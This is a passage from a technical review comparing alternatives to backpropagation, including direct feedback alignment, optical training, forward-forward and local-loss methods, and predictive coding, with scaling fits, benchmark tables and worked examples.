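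- They ignored residual connections (the shortcuts around a block's layers) when sending the signal backward. The feedback then had to pass through the feedforward layers before it reached attention, which had often struggled to align when it received random feedback directly.
- They used ReLU on the forward pass but replaced its slope on the backward pass with that of tanh, a smooth function with bounded output. Using tanh in both directions had narrowed the gap but made both methods worse.

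The last block learned entirely by backpropagation. All the other blocks shared one random table, so the feedback took almost no computation.

Filipovich and colleagues counted the cost of direct feedback alignment as $4ND$ operations, leaving out the backpropagation inside the blocks. By their own estimate, including it would have brought the cost to about $6ND$, the same as for full backpropagation. For each method, they then found the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and fitted the law

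$$\mathcal{L}(C) = (C_c\,C)^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $C_c$ sets the height of the curve and $\alpha$ is the compute exponent. To cut the loss by 10%, compute must grow by a factor of $0.9^{1/\alpha}$, whatever the value of $C_c$. That gives the following results.

| What trains the network | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to cut loss by 10% |
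|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.071 | 15% | 4.4 times |
| Direct feedback alignment | −0.040 | 9% | 14 times |
| Backpropagation in the last block only | −0.019 | 4% | about 260 times |

Direct feedback alignment was clearly better than training only the last block, so the lower blocks learned something useful from its random feedback. But it was worse than backpropagation at every level of compute tested, and the gap widened as compute grew.

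Using less compute per training step can't make up for such a weak exponent. Filipovich and colleagues considered a very optimistic case in which direct feedback alignment needed only $2ND$ compute, a third of what backpropagation needs, and it still performed worse throughout. With an exponent of −0.040, three times as much training with the same compute lowers the loss by only about 4%. Backpropagation's faster improvement would cancel that benefit once the compute budget had grown about fourfold.

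The published values of $C_c$ look wrong. With them, the printed formula gives a loss of 0.56 for backpropagation and 0.37 for direct feedback alignment at one petaflop-day of compute (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day). Both losses are implausibly low for a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, and they put direct feedback alignment ahead of backpropagation, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The exponents, which give the slopes of the curves, do not depend on these constants.

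The curves also can't be extended far enough to show how large the gap would be for a frontier model. The models cover only about one order of magnitude in size, and GPT-3 has 344 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Backpropagation's exponent of −0.071 is steeper than the −0.05 or so that Kaplan and colleagues found over a wider range. The formula also has no term for irreducible loss, the part that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. With such a term, both curves would eventually flatten, and backpropagation's would probably do so first.

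Filipovich and colleagues did not fully explore learning-rate schedules or network shapes either, though they thought the gap was too large for this to change the outcome. Their result also applies to only one alternative to backpropagation, direct feedback alignment with fixed random feedback. Their study is still the most informative test of this method on language, because they measured how the gap changes with scale.

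### How much learned feedback helps

GrAPE's learned feedback tables did better than fixed ones on WikiText-103. We can use the backpropagation exponent to roughly convert the gaps in perplexity into compute. A perplexity of 52.0 is a loss of 3.95 per token, and 29.8 is a loss of 3.39. By the fitted law, backpropagation would need about 8 times the compute to lower the loss that much, so the random feedback wasted roughly seven eighths of the compute. The next table shows the same calculation for the other results. "Calibrated" means the network took one step of full backpropagation every epoch.

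| Method | Perplexity, feedback per block | Rough compute penalty | Perplexity, feedback per sub-layer | Rough compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 52.0 | 8 times | 93.3 | 60 times |
| The same, calibrated | 42.7 | 4 times | 78.8 | 35 times |
| GrAPE | 42.3 | 4 times | 81.1 | 40 times |
| GrAPE, calibrated | 33.1 | 1.5 times | 67.3 | 20 times |

These penalties are approximate, because the exponent comes from different models, trained on different text and for a single pass through the data. Learning the feedback helped about as much as calibrating fixed feedback every epoch, and doing both helped much more. With feedback per block, calibrated GrAPE's penalty of 1.5 times falls within the 1.3 to 1.7 times speedup that Caillon and colleagues estimated as an optimistic limit. At this size, the method might therefore roughly break even with backpropagation if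 someone wrote software that fully exploited its parallelism. The penalties are far larger without backpropagation through whole blocks, so most of the method's success depends on keeping backpropagation within them.

Nobody appears to have published a compute exponent for GrAPE or any other form of learned direct feedback. Without one, we cannot tell whether better feedback would stop the gap from widening or only make it smaller at the start. The most recent improvement to direct feedback, the nonlinear method of Lin and colleagues, has been tried on images but not on language.

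### A billion parameters trained with light

The largest transformer trained with direct feedback alignment has 1.07 billion parameters. Wang, Müller and colleagues trained it in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), using LightOn's optical processor to compute the feedback. PNAS later published the study.

The method needs random feedback weights, but their values can be unknown, so the processor can use scattered light to supply them. A chip covered in tiny mirrors writes the error onto a laser beam as a pattern of bright and dark pixels. The beam passes through a material that scatters it, so each point on the far side receives a random mixture of the input pixels. A camera records the result. This multiplies the error by a huge table of random numbers, and it takes the same time whatever the table's size, up to about a million inputs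 and two million outputs. The mirrors can only be on or off, so the researchers rounded each number in the error to −1, 0 or 1, then combined several camera images to recover the feedback signal.

About 330 million of the transformer's parameters received the optical signal directly, which is roughly the number of weights in the feedforward layers of 39 of its 40 blocks. Backpropagation carried the signal through the rest of each block and from the first block to the embeddings. The last block and the output layer received the true gradient. Wang and colleagues also used the changes to residual connections and slopes that Filipovich and colleagues introduced.

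The model learned to produce text laid out as film dialogue, with characters' names in capitals, but the lines had little logical connection. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's context of only 24 tokens, which they had shortened because every token needs its own optical projection. Even with the short context, training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 hours for backpropagation on a graphics chip. They estimated that with the 1,024-token context of GPT-2, an OpenAI model of similar size, the same number of epochs would take more than a month optically and 100 hours with backpropagation.

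The training data came to about 1.2 million tokens, or one token for every 900 parameters. The largest model in the study by Filipovich and colleagues had 59 tokens for every parameter. A billion-parameter model can quickly memorize such a small dataset, and on held-out dialogue the backpropagation run began to overfit after processing about 6 million tokens. The optical run ended with a lower test loss, but only because it learned more slowly and had not yet begun to overfit. Its training loss was higher than backpropagation's even when both used settings chosen to suit optical training, and backpropagation did better still with settings chosen for it.

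The experiment shows that direct feedback can stably train a stack of 40 blocks, even when the signal is noisy and starts from only three possible values. But it used so little text that it gives almost no evidence about how well the method would work with the amounts of data that large models need.

Wang and colleagues got better results on tasks with larger inputs and outputs, which suit the processor. A vision transformer for climate projections, with 134 million parameters, did about as well with optical feedback as with backpropagation. On the same task, they also trained a four-layer fully connected network in which 1.03 billion parameters received the optical signal directly. It did much better with optical feedback than with backpropagation, but they had again chosen the settings for optical training. Gradients in such wide layers need careful normalization, which the camera provides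 automatically.

To see whether optics could save time, they trained large fully connected networks on artificial data. With 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, a training step took 13.09 milliseconds per example with the optical processor and 13.39 with backpropagation. The optical processor stayed faster up to 2.7 billion parameters, with both methods moving data in and out of the graphics chip's memory. In a network with 100 layers of 4,200 neurons, backpropagation used 26.1 joules per example, while direct feedback alignment used 21.6 on the graphics chip alone and 19.6 with optics. About two thirds of the saving therefore came from the training method and the rest from the optics. These figures don't measure the energy needed to reach a given loss.

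A large transformer would probably gain even less from the optics. When all blocks share one random table, as in the study by Filipovich and colleagues, multiplying by it takes about $1/(12n)$ as much computation as a forward pass, where $n$ is the number of blocks. For a model with 96 blocks, that is less than a thousandth. An optical processor can speed up this multiplication, but the forward pass, the weight updates and the backpropagation inside the blocks still need electronic chips.

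### Fine-tuning models that backpropagation has trained

Direct feedback might still be useful for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model to a new task with a small amount of extra data. Standard direct feedback alignment does badly at this. Refinetti and colleagues showed that a network trained from scratch gradually develops weights that match its random feedback. The weights of a model trained with backpropagation don't match the feedback, and a short period of fine-tuning may not change that.

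Lee (2025), in *Improving Direct Feedback Alignment Fine-tuning with Feedback-Weight Matching*, devoted a master's thesis to a remedy. It became a paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026: *Enabling Fine-Tuning of Direct Feedback Alignment via Feedback-Weight Matching*. Before fine-tuning starts, the program chooses feedback tables whose products come close to the pretrained weights:

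$$B_l\,B_{l-1}^{\top} \approx W_l$$

It then replaces the weights with those products, so the weights and feedback match from the first step. After that, it applies ordinary direct feedback alignment with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

This raised the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.10 to 0.76 on a language task. According to a summary by Papernotes, the task was rating how similar two sentences are, and the model was a small version of BERT, an older language model. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.53, where 0 is no better than chance. According to the summary, the method still performs worse than backpropagation and cannot directly match the attention layers' query, key and value weights.

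Replacing the weights may also discard some of what the model has learned. In the standard method, each feedback table has one column per output, so for a task with ten classes the product of two tables has at most ten independent directions, while a pretrained layer can have hundreds. In any case, the method starts from a model already trained with backpropagation, and that training takes by far the most computation.

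Random feedback is even less useful when fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only a small number of added ones, because the frozen weights cannot adapt to match the feedback. *LoCA* (2026) found almost no alignment in a frozen language model (−0.005 on average). To improve it, *LoCA* ran one backward pass through the model, recorded the true gradients, and fitted a fixed feedback table to them for each layer. Keeping only the eight strongest directions of each table gave an alignment of 0.3 to 0.5 on the examples used for the fit, though this may fall as fine-tuning changes the model.

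## Forward-forward and other layer-by-layer objectives

With a local objective, each layer, or small block of layers, trains only on its own loss. Unlike feedback alignment and target propagation, this requires no error or target from the output. The best-known method of this kind is the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in December 2022. It replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data. Every layer learns to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data.

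### Training one layer

Hinton measured the strength of a layer's response by its goodness, the sum of its squared activations. A logistic function compares the goodness with a threshold $\theta$ and turns it into a probability that the data are real:

$$G_l = \sum_i h_{l,i}^2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_l-\theta)}}$$

If $G^{+}$ is the goodness for real data and $G^{-}$ the goodness for false data, the layer's loss is

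$$\mathcal{L}_l = \log\left(1+e^{\theta-G^{+}}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{G^{-}-\theta}\right)$$

To train a classifier, the program writes the label into the image. With ten classes, it turns the first ten pixels black, then turns one white to mark the class. Real data carry the right label, and false data are the same images with a random wrong label. They differ only in the label, so a layer can tell them apart only by learning which images go with which labels. Hinton also used masks to make false images, which allows training without labels.

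An example layer has two ReLU neurons and three inputs: one image pixel and two label pixels, for classes A and B. The image pixel is 1 and the correct label is A, so the real input is (1, 1, 0) and the false one is (1, 0, 1). The first neuron has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the second has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the threshold is 2.

At first, the false input has a goodness of 2.5 and the real input has a goodness of 2. The slope of the loss with respect to an activation $h$ is $-2(1-p)h$ for the real input and $2ph$ for the false one. The slope is therefore −1 for both neurons on the real input, and 1.87 for the first neuron and 0.62 for the second on the false input. Each weight's gradient is its neuron's slope times the input, summed over the two passes. After one step at a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.41, 0.60 and 0.81 for the first neuron and 0.54, 0.60 and −0.06 for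 the second.

| | Real input, before | Real input, after | False input, before | False input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.01 and 1.14 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 1.23 and 0.48 |
| Goodness | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 1.73 |
| Probability of being real | 50% | 58% | 62% | 43% |

The step needs derivatives only within the layer, so it avoids weight transport between layers and backward locking, and the program can discard the layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Hinton said the method still works when the exact details of the forward computation are unknown, according to TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022). That could make it useful on analog hardware.

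To classify a new image, the program tries every possible label, adds up the goodness across the layers and picks the label with the highest total, so a task with 1,000 classes takes 1,000 forward passes. A shortcut is to enter a neutral label and train an ordinary classifier on the activations. *Contrastive Forward-Forward* (Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji, 2025) found that the shortcut reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.2% to 65.3%.

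### What passes between layers

In the example, the real input now produces activations with a length of 1.52, and the false input produces activations with a length of 1.32. If the program passed these on unchanged, the next layer could separate the inputs by length alone, without learning anything new. The program therefore divides each set of activations by its length. The next layer receives about (0.67, 0.75) for the real input and (0.93, 0.36) for the false one, which differ only in direction.

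When this normalization fixes the length of a layer's activation vector at 1, the average activation shrinks as the layer gets wider. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026) showed in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* that the goodness of deeper layers then collapses. They recommend keeping the average squared activation constant instead.

They also found a flaw in versions of the loss that compare the two goodness values with each other instead of with a threshold. Doubling all the weights quadruples both values, so the difference in the example would grow from 0.59 to 2.36, and the loss would fall even though the layer had learned nothing. Giannitrapani and Frezza fixed this with a goodness that does not depend on the scale of the weights. The change closed between 16% and 61% of the gap to backpropagation, as measured by simple classifiers trained on the networks' activations. Hinton's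 threshold also keeps the weights from growing out of control, but it brought no similar gain.

A more basic weakness is that lower layers get no information about what higher layers need. An edge detector in the first layer may reveal little about an image's class by itself, yet be very useful once a later layer combines edges into shapes. Backpropagation gives the detector credit for this, while forward-forward rewards the first layer only for what it can distinguish on its own. Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji describe a related risk that an early layer will pull images of the same class as close together as its crude features allow, leaving later layers less room to improve. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) found that layer accuracy fell with depth in a convolutional network trained with forward-forward.

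Hinton's own results were on small networks. A network with four layers of 2,000 neurons reached 98.6% accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Hinton reported 54 to 59% for forward-forward and 61 to 63% for backpropagation. *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* (2023) reproduced the method and reported 98.0% on MNIST and 54.0% on CIFAR-10.

### Is the problem locality or goodness?

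Forward-forward makes the error signal local and replaces the usual classification loss with goodness. *Mono-Forward* (Gong, Li and Abdulla, 2025) separated these changes by training fully connected networks with different combinations of them.

In one variant, they kept the goodness loss but applied it only at the top of the network and sent its error back through all the layers. In another, they compared the right label with every wrong label instead of one chosen at random. If $f^{+}$ is the goodness for the right label and $f_i$ the goodness for wrong label $i$, the loss becomes

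$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f^{+}}}{e^{f^{+}} + \sum_i e^{f_i}}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use, with goodness as the score for each class. A third variant, Mono-Forward, uses no false data. It attaches a linear classifier to each layer, and the classifier's loss trains only that layer and the classifier.

| Loss | Error signal | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
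| Goodness, one wrong label | Local | 97.4% | 48.8% |
| Goodness, one wrong label | Whole network | 98.0% | 53.7% |
| Goodness, all wrong labels | Local | 97.8% | 53.9% |
| Goodness, all wrong labels | Whole network | 98.1% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary classifier on each layer (Mono-Forward) | Local | 98.7% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary classifier (backpropagation) | Whole network | 98.7% | 58.9% |

Using goodness evidently hurt accuracy more here than training locally did. With all the wrong labels included, sending the error through the whole network made almost no difference. Replacing goodness with ordinary classifiers closed nearly the whole gap, even though training stayed local. The version with all the wrong labels was still 5 points behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10, although its loss has the same form. The remaining differences are that it takes the label as part of its input and uses sums of squares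 as class scores.

However, fully connected networks are a weak test of credit assignment, as the CIFAR-10 results of Bartunov and colleagues showed. In a four-layer convolutional network, Mono-Forward reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.2% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, local training lowered accuracy by 7 points even with the better loss, from 70.4% with backpropagation to 63.3%.

Mono-Forward's gain therefore comes from replacing the new objective with an older idea, training each layer with its own classifier. *Deep Supervised Learning Using Local Errors* did this in 2017 and found that backpropagation performed clearly better on CIFAR-10. It also found that training the layer classifiers, instead of keeping their random weights fixed, significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10.

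Layer classifiers can do well even when the layers beneath them are untrained. *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* attached trained classifiers to convolutional layers that kept their random starting weights, and reached 67.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training the layers with direct feedback alignment raised this to only 69.5%. Even the version with untrained layers beat Hinton's forward-forward result by about 8 points, though convolution gave it an advantage.

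Most later methods called forward-forward drop the false data and use the label directly in each layer's loss. They differ in how they turn activations into class scores.

| Method | What each layer's loss rewards | How the layer produces class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward | High goodness for right labels, low for wrong ones | Tries each label in turn |
| Contrastive forward-forward | Similar activations for images of the same class | It does not; a final classifier learns from the labels |
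| Adaptive spatial goodness encoding | Correct classification | Fixed random weights |
| Covariance-aware goodness | Correct classification | Classifier trained on the labels |
| Mono-Forward | Correct classification | Classifier trained on the labels |

### From CIFAR to ImageNet

Early convolutional versions of forward-forward assigned a separate group of channels to each class, so a layer needed at least 1,000 channels for ImageNet. Adaptive spatial goodness encoding removes this requirement. It divides each channel's activations into patches and computes the average squared activation in each patch. Fixed random weights turn these averages into class scores, and the cross-entropy loss on those scores trains the layer. A final classifier learns from the combined activations of nearly all the layers, but its error does not update them.

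Gong, Staszewski and Xu compared the method with backpropagation on VGG8, a network with seven convolutional layers.

| Test | Adaptive spatial goodness encoding | Backpropagation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 69.1% | 3.8 |
| ImageNet | 23.0% | 46.2% | 23.1 |

One method nearly matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 but was half as accurate on ImageNet, where the baseline was weak. The ImageNet networks trained for only 45 epochs. Gong, Staszewski and Xu acknowledge that layer-by-layer training generally takes longer to converge, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

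Larger networks did better. VGG11 reached 26.2%, and a ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels reached 51.6%, but neither result has a backpropagation baseline. In the feedback alignment experiments described earlier, backpropagation reached about 70% with a ResNet-18 of normal width.

*Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) also passed 25% accuracy on ImageNet. Each layer learns one reference direction per class and classifies an image by comparing its activations with these directions, which takes a single forward pass. The method reached 66.0% with transfer learning, but this result does not measure how well it learns from scratch because transfer learning reuses features from earlier training.

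The highest ImageNet figure in the comparison by Gong, Staszewski and Xu is 69.2%, for a ResNet-18 trained with recursive local representation alignment. That method gives each layer a target derived from the layer above, so its objectives depend on other layers. The comparison lists no backpropagation baseline for that network.

### Covariance-aware goodness and the size of the blocks

Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, argue that goodness discards too much information. The squared activation of each channel shows how strongly that channel responded, but not which channels responded together. They therefore mix the channels before squaring. With two channels $f_1$ and $f_2$ and learned weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

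$$(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2)^2 = w_1^2 f_1^2 + w_2^2 f_2^2 + 2\,w_1 w_2\, f_1 f_2$$

The last term is large only when both channels are active in the same place. The method also measures goodness over regions of two sizes, and a classifier trained on the labels takes the results in every layer as input.

They tested it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with full-size images. With VGG-16, plain channel-by-channel goodness reached 64.9% accuracy. Mixing the channels alone raised this to 67.2%, using two region sizes alone raised it to 68.6%, and doing both raised it to 71.6%. Adding a small correction at the boundaries between groups of layers raised it to 73.0%. When Jiang and colleagues ran adaptive spatial goodness encoding on the same kind of network, it reached 59.4%. That method's layer classifiers have fixed random weights, which may explain part of the difference.

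They then tried block-wise backpropagation, with one local loss at the end of each block. Little else in the set-up changed, so the results measure fairly directly how accuracy depends on block size.

| Convolutional layers per block | ImageNet-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Peak memory on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 50.3% | 10.2 GB |
| 2 | 78.2% | 50.2% | 8.9 GB |
| 4 | 84.0% | 54.5% | 8.7 GB |
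| Backpropagation through the whole network | 87.6% | 54.2% | 16.8 GB |

Increasing the block size from one layer to four closed three quarters of the gap with backpropagation on ImageNet-100 and all of it on Tiny ImageNet. Four-layer blocks also used the least memory, because the program had fewer layer losses to process at once. The comparison with backpropagation is not exact, because the backpropagation network was a standard VGG-16 with 135 million parameters, while the others had 30 to 35 million.

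Distance-forward learning, a 2024 variant, was also more accurate when trained in larger blocks. Gong, Li and Abdulla list its accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 48.2% when trained layer by layer and 59.0% when trained in blocks. On CIFAR-10, they list 84.8% and 88.2%.

Results on small images can hide the weaknesses of strictly local training. On CIFAR-100, the covariance-aware method scored 70.8%, slightly above backpropagation's 70.2%. On ImageNet-100, which has the same number of classes, it trailed backpropagation by nearly 15 points. The images were larger and the network was twice as deep, so the lower layers had more to learn and less information about how the upper layers would use their output. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on full ImageNet.

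### Contrastive forward-forward on vision transformers

Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji applied forward-forward to vision transformers and replaced goodness with a contrastive loss. For each image $i$, the loss compares the similarity of its activations $f_i$ to those of images $p$ in the same class with their similarity to all the other images $a$ in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{f_i \cdot f_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{f_i \cdot f_a/\tau}}$$

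Here $P$ is the set of images in the same class as $i$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. To keep early layers from clustering each class too soon, the method adds a margin to the similarity of images in the same class and caps the sum at 1. The margin falls steadily from 0.4 in the first layer to 0.1 in the last, so raising a same-class similarity above 0.6 doesn't reduce the first layer's loss.

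The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Augmentation means altering the training images at random so that the network cannot simply memorize them.

| Vision transformer | Backpropagation, light augmentation | Contrastive forward-forward, light augmentation | Backpropagation, heavy augmentation | Contrastive forward-forward, heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 76.9% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
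| 6 blocks | 76.7% | 79.7% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| 7 blocks | 77.0% | 80.0% | 87.6% | 85.4% |

The local method scored about 3 points higher than backpropagation with light augmentation and 2 to 5 points lower with heavy augmentation. Its advantage seems to come from less overfitting. It also did better when Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji removed half of the training images, reaching 80.6% with the six-block network, compared with 78.3% for backpropagation. This advantage is useful when data are scarce, but overfitting is much less of a problem for large language models.

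These networks were small, and each "layer" was a whole transformer block, so the method uses backpropagation inside every block. The method may work because these blocks are so powerful, since Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji expect a convolutional layer to be too weak to group images by class early in the network.

On harder tasks, they reported top-5 accuracy for CIFAR-100 and top-10 accuracy for Tiny ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues list two of these figures, 80.4% and 73.2%, beside other methods' top-1 accuracies, which misleadingly makes contrastive forward-forward look far more accurate than the others.

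### Why synthetic tests are misleading

Tests on artificial data can make local training look as if it scales better than backpropagation. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built a strong variant of forward-forward and compared it with backpropagation on artificial data and real images. The variant resembles adaptive spatial goodness encoding, with a fixed random classifier in each layer. Each layer also has a learned temperature that scales the goodness before classification, and a final classifier combines the layers.

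For the artificial task, a small random network labelled 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples, each made of 50 numbers. Chen trained networks with four hidden layers of 128 neurons to predict the labels, varying the number of classes from 5 to 50 and running each test with five random seeds. The main backpropagation baseline also had these layers and a loss at each one, but it sent errors back through the whole network.

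The local method was 0.2 points behind this baseline with 5 classes and 2.0 points ahead with 50. It also beat a plain backpropagation network by 1.3 to 3.4 points with 15 or more classes, although a group of backpropagation networks with four times as many parameters beat it at every number of classes. From these results alone, local training might seem to get relatively better as tasks grow.

On real images the trend went the other way. Chen trained VGG8 for 400 epochs with each method, using the same training recipe.

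| Test | Chen's local method | Backpropagation with a loss at every layer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 93.7% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 73.2% | 5.9 |

A second random seed gave almost the same gaps. Plain backpropagation with a single classifier did even better on CIFAR-10, reaching 94.8%.

Chen's explanation is that adding classes to the artificial task mostly adds outputs, while adding them to a set of photographs also forces the network to make finer distinctions, such as telling a maple from an oak instead of a tree from a truck. To test this, Chen used CIFAR-100, which labels the same images with both 100 narrow classes and 20 broad ones. After 50 epochs, the local method trailed by 8.0 points on the broad classes and 11.4 on the narrow ones. This fits the explanation, but neither method had finished learning. By 400 epochs the gap on the narrow classes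 had shrunk by 5.4 points, which is more than the 3.4-point difference between the broad and narrow results at 50 epochs.

The study also can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from local training, because the two methods differed in how far they propagated errors, in their layer losses, and in whether the layer classifiers could learn. Chen acknowledges this and suggests changing one of these at a time.

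Chen's local method reached only 49.4% on ImageNet-100 with VGG11. Chen calls this a ceiling for real data and compares it with 75.6% for a ResNet-50 that learned its features through backpropagation without labels. Jiang and colleagues reached 73.0% on the same test with one layer per block, so 49.4% was a limit of Chen's variant, not of local training in general. Backpropagation still has a large lead over both.

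### Helper classifiers and self-supervised blocks

Local training predates forward-forward, and much of it never used goodness. In 2019, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trained convolutional networks greedily, using a temporary classifier to train each layer before adding the next. Giannitrapani and Frezza cite this work as evidence that local training can scale to ImageNet. A 2020 follow-up by the same three researchers, decoupled greedy learning, attached small helper networks to blocks of layers so that all the blocks could train at once. Each block could also train on stored outputs from the block below instead of waiting for new ones.

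Nøkland and Eidnes (2019) gave each layer two losses, one for predicting the label and one for producing similar activations for similar examples. Helper classifiers of this kind usually learn along with the layer, unlike the fixed random classifiers in Chen's variant, and the layer gets an exact gradient through them. A helper with several layers can approximate how later layers might use the features of the layer below it, which partly makes up for the missing error signal from those layers. However, this requires backpropagating the error through the helper.

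Other local objectives need no labels. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) trained separate blocks to preserve information shared by different parts of the same input. Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023) also used self-supervised training in blocks. Such objectives may suit lower layers better than classification does, because a layer can learn generally useful features without predicting the class too early.

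Jiang and colleagues credit InfoPro (2021) and AugLocal (2024) with making local training practical at ImageNet scale. Both divide the network into blocks, use backpropagation within each block and add helper classifiers with several layers. As with covariance-aware goodness, the strongest local methods let errors travel through several layers of weights.

NoProp borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For classification, it trains each block separately to remove noise from a label. Jiang and colleagues list its accuracy as 46.1% on CIFAR-100 and 25.7% on Tiny ImageNet, where their own method reached 70.8% and 50.3%.

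### Memory and speed

On a single chip, Jiang and colleagues measured memory savings of 39 to 48% over standard backpropagation. Chen made a harder comparison, training VGG11 on full-size images using a laptop chip with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Peak memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backpropagation | 8.2 GB | 14 |
| Backpropagation with recomputation | 6.4 GB | 92 |
| Backpropagation in two half-batches | 4.2 GB | 157 |
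| Chen's local method | 7.9 GB | 138 |

Standard backpropagation ran out of device memory and had to move data to the computer's main memory, which made it very slow. Splitting each batch in two and adding up the gradients solved the problem. With this change, backpropagation used about half as much memory as the local method and was 14% faster. The local method might have a larger advantage in much deeper networks, which Chen did not test.

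Layer classifiers can increase memory use. In Mono-Forward, each classifier needs a weight for every pair of activation and class. A layer with 64 channels at 224 × 224 pixels has 3.2 million activations, so with 1,000 classes its classifier would need 3.2 billion weights. Gong, Li and Abdulla report that for this reason the method can use more memory than backpropagation on convolutional networks. On MLP-Mixers, which are image networks built entirely from fully connected layers, it used at least 58% less memory than backpropagation.

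The strongest argument for local training is that it can run faster across many chips. If every layer has its own chip, the first layer can start on a new batch while the second works on the previous one. A network with $L$ layers then processes $N$ batches in $N+L-1$ steps instead of $NL$. But backpropagation can also use several chips, each with a copy of the network and part of the batch. Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji measured a speedup of 1.8 times over a simple version of that approach on two chips, using a transformer with only two blocks. Jiang and colleagues calculated a theoretical speedup of 5.2 times for VGG-16 with one layer per block, but only 1.9 times with four layers per block, the setting that came closest to backpropagation's accuracy.

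## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

With a purely local loss, a lower layer is trained without any signal from the layers above it. Predictive coding passes that signal down one layer at a time. The program supplies the right answer, the network's activations shift until they fit both the input and the answer as well as possible, and then the weights change. Equilibrium propagation can train any network or physical device that settles like this. In June 2026, a combination of the two methods came within 1.5 points of backpropagation on full ImageNet, but training took 12 times as long.

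### How a predictive coding network learns

Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz turned it into a training method for layered networks in 2017. In the usual version for classifiers, each layer predicts the activations of the next one. The prediction $\mu_l$ is what an ordinary forward pass would compute from the layer below, and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

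$$\mu_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l), \qquad \varepsilon_l = h_l - \mu_l, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \|\varepsilon_l\|^2$$

A training step starts with a forward pass, after which every prediction is exact and the energy is zero. The program then sets the output to the right answer, which creates an error there. It holds the weights still and repeatedly moves the hidden activations in the direction that lowers the energy:

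$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \lambda\left[\,W_{l+1}^{\top}\big(\varepsilon_{l+1} \odot \sigma'(a_{l+1})\big) - \varepsilon_l\right]$$

The first term in the brackets moves the layer's activations toward values that would better predict the layer above. The second pulls them back toward what the layer below predicts. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as common values for the settling rate $\lambda$. Once the activations have settled, each weight takes one step that lowers the energy further. The step depends only on the error at the weight's receiving end and the activation at its sending end.

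A chain of three weights shows how the error spreads. The weights and the input are all 1, and there are no biases or nonlinear functions, so the forward pass gives every layer an activation of 1. The target is 2 and the settling rate is 0.1.

| | Error at the first layer | Error at the second layer | Error at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before settling | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one step | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
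| After two steps | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Fully settled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Backpropagation would give all three layers an error signal of the same size. After two settling steps, the first layer's error is only a hundredth of the original output error, and it takes 26 steps to come within 10% of its final value. If the program changed the weights after two steps, almost all the change would go to the last weight, and the update's alignment with the true gradient would be 0.68, compared with 0.98 after full settling.

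The match is close because the activations stop moving only when the two terms in the brackets cancel:

$$\varepsilon_l = W_{l+1}^{\top}\big(\varepsilon_{l+1} \odot \sigma'(a_{l+1})\big)$$

This is backpropagation's rule for passing errors down, except that the slopes come from the settled network instead of the forward pass. Like backpropagation, it uses the transposed forward weights, so the weight transport problem remains.

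### Comparing two settled states

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced a more general method in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). It applies to systems that settle to a point where some energy $E$ stops changing, such as Hopfield networks, whose neurons influence one another through two-way connections, or certain electrical circuits. The system first settles with only the input fixed. The program then adds a small multiple $\beta$ of the cost $C$, which measures the output's error, so the total energy becomes $F = E + \beta C$. This nudges the output toward the right answer, and the system settles again. The difference between the two states gives an estimate of the gradient for the weights $\theta$:

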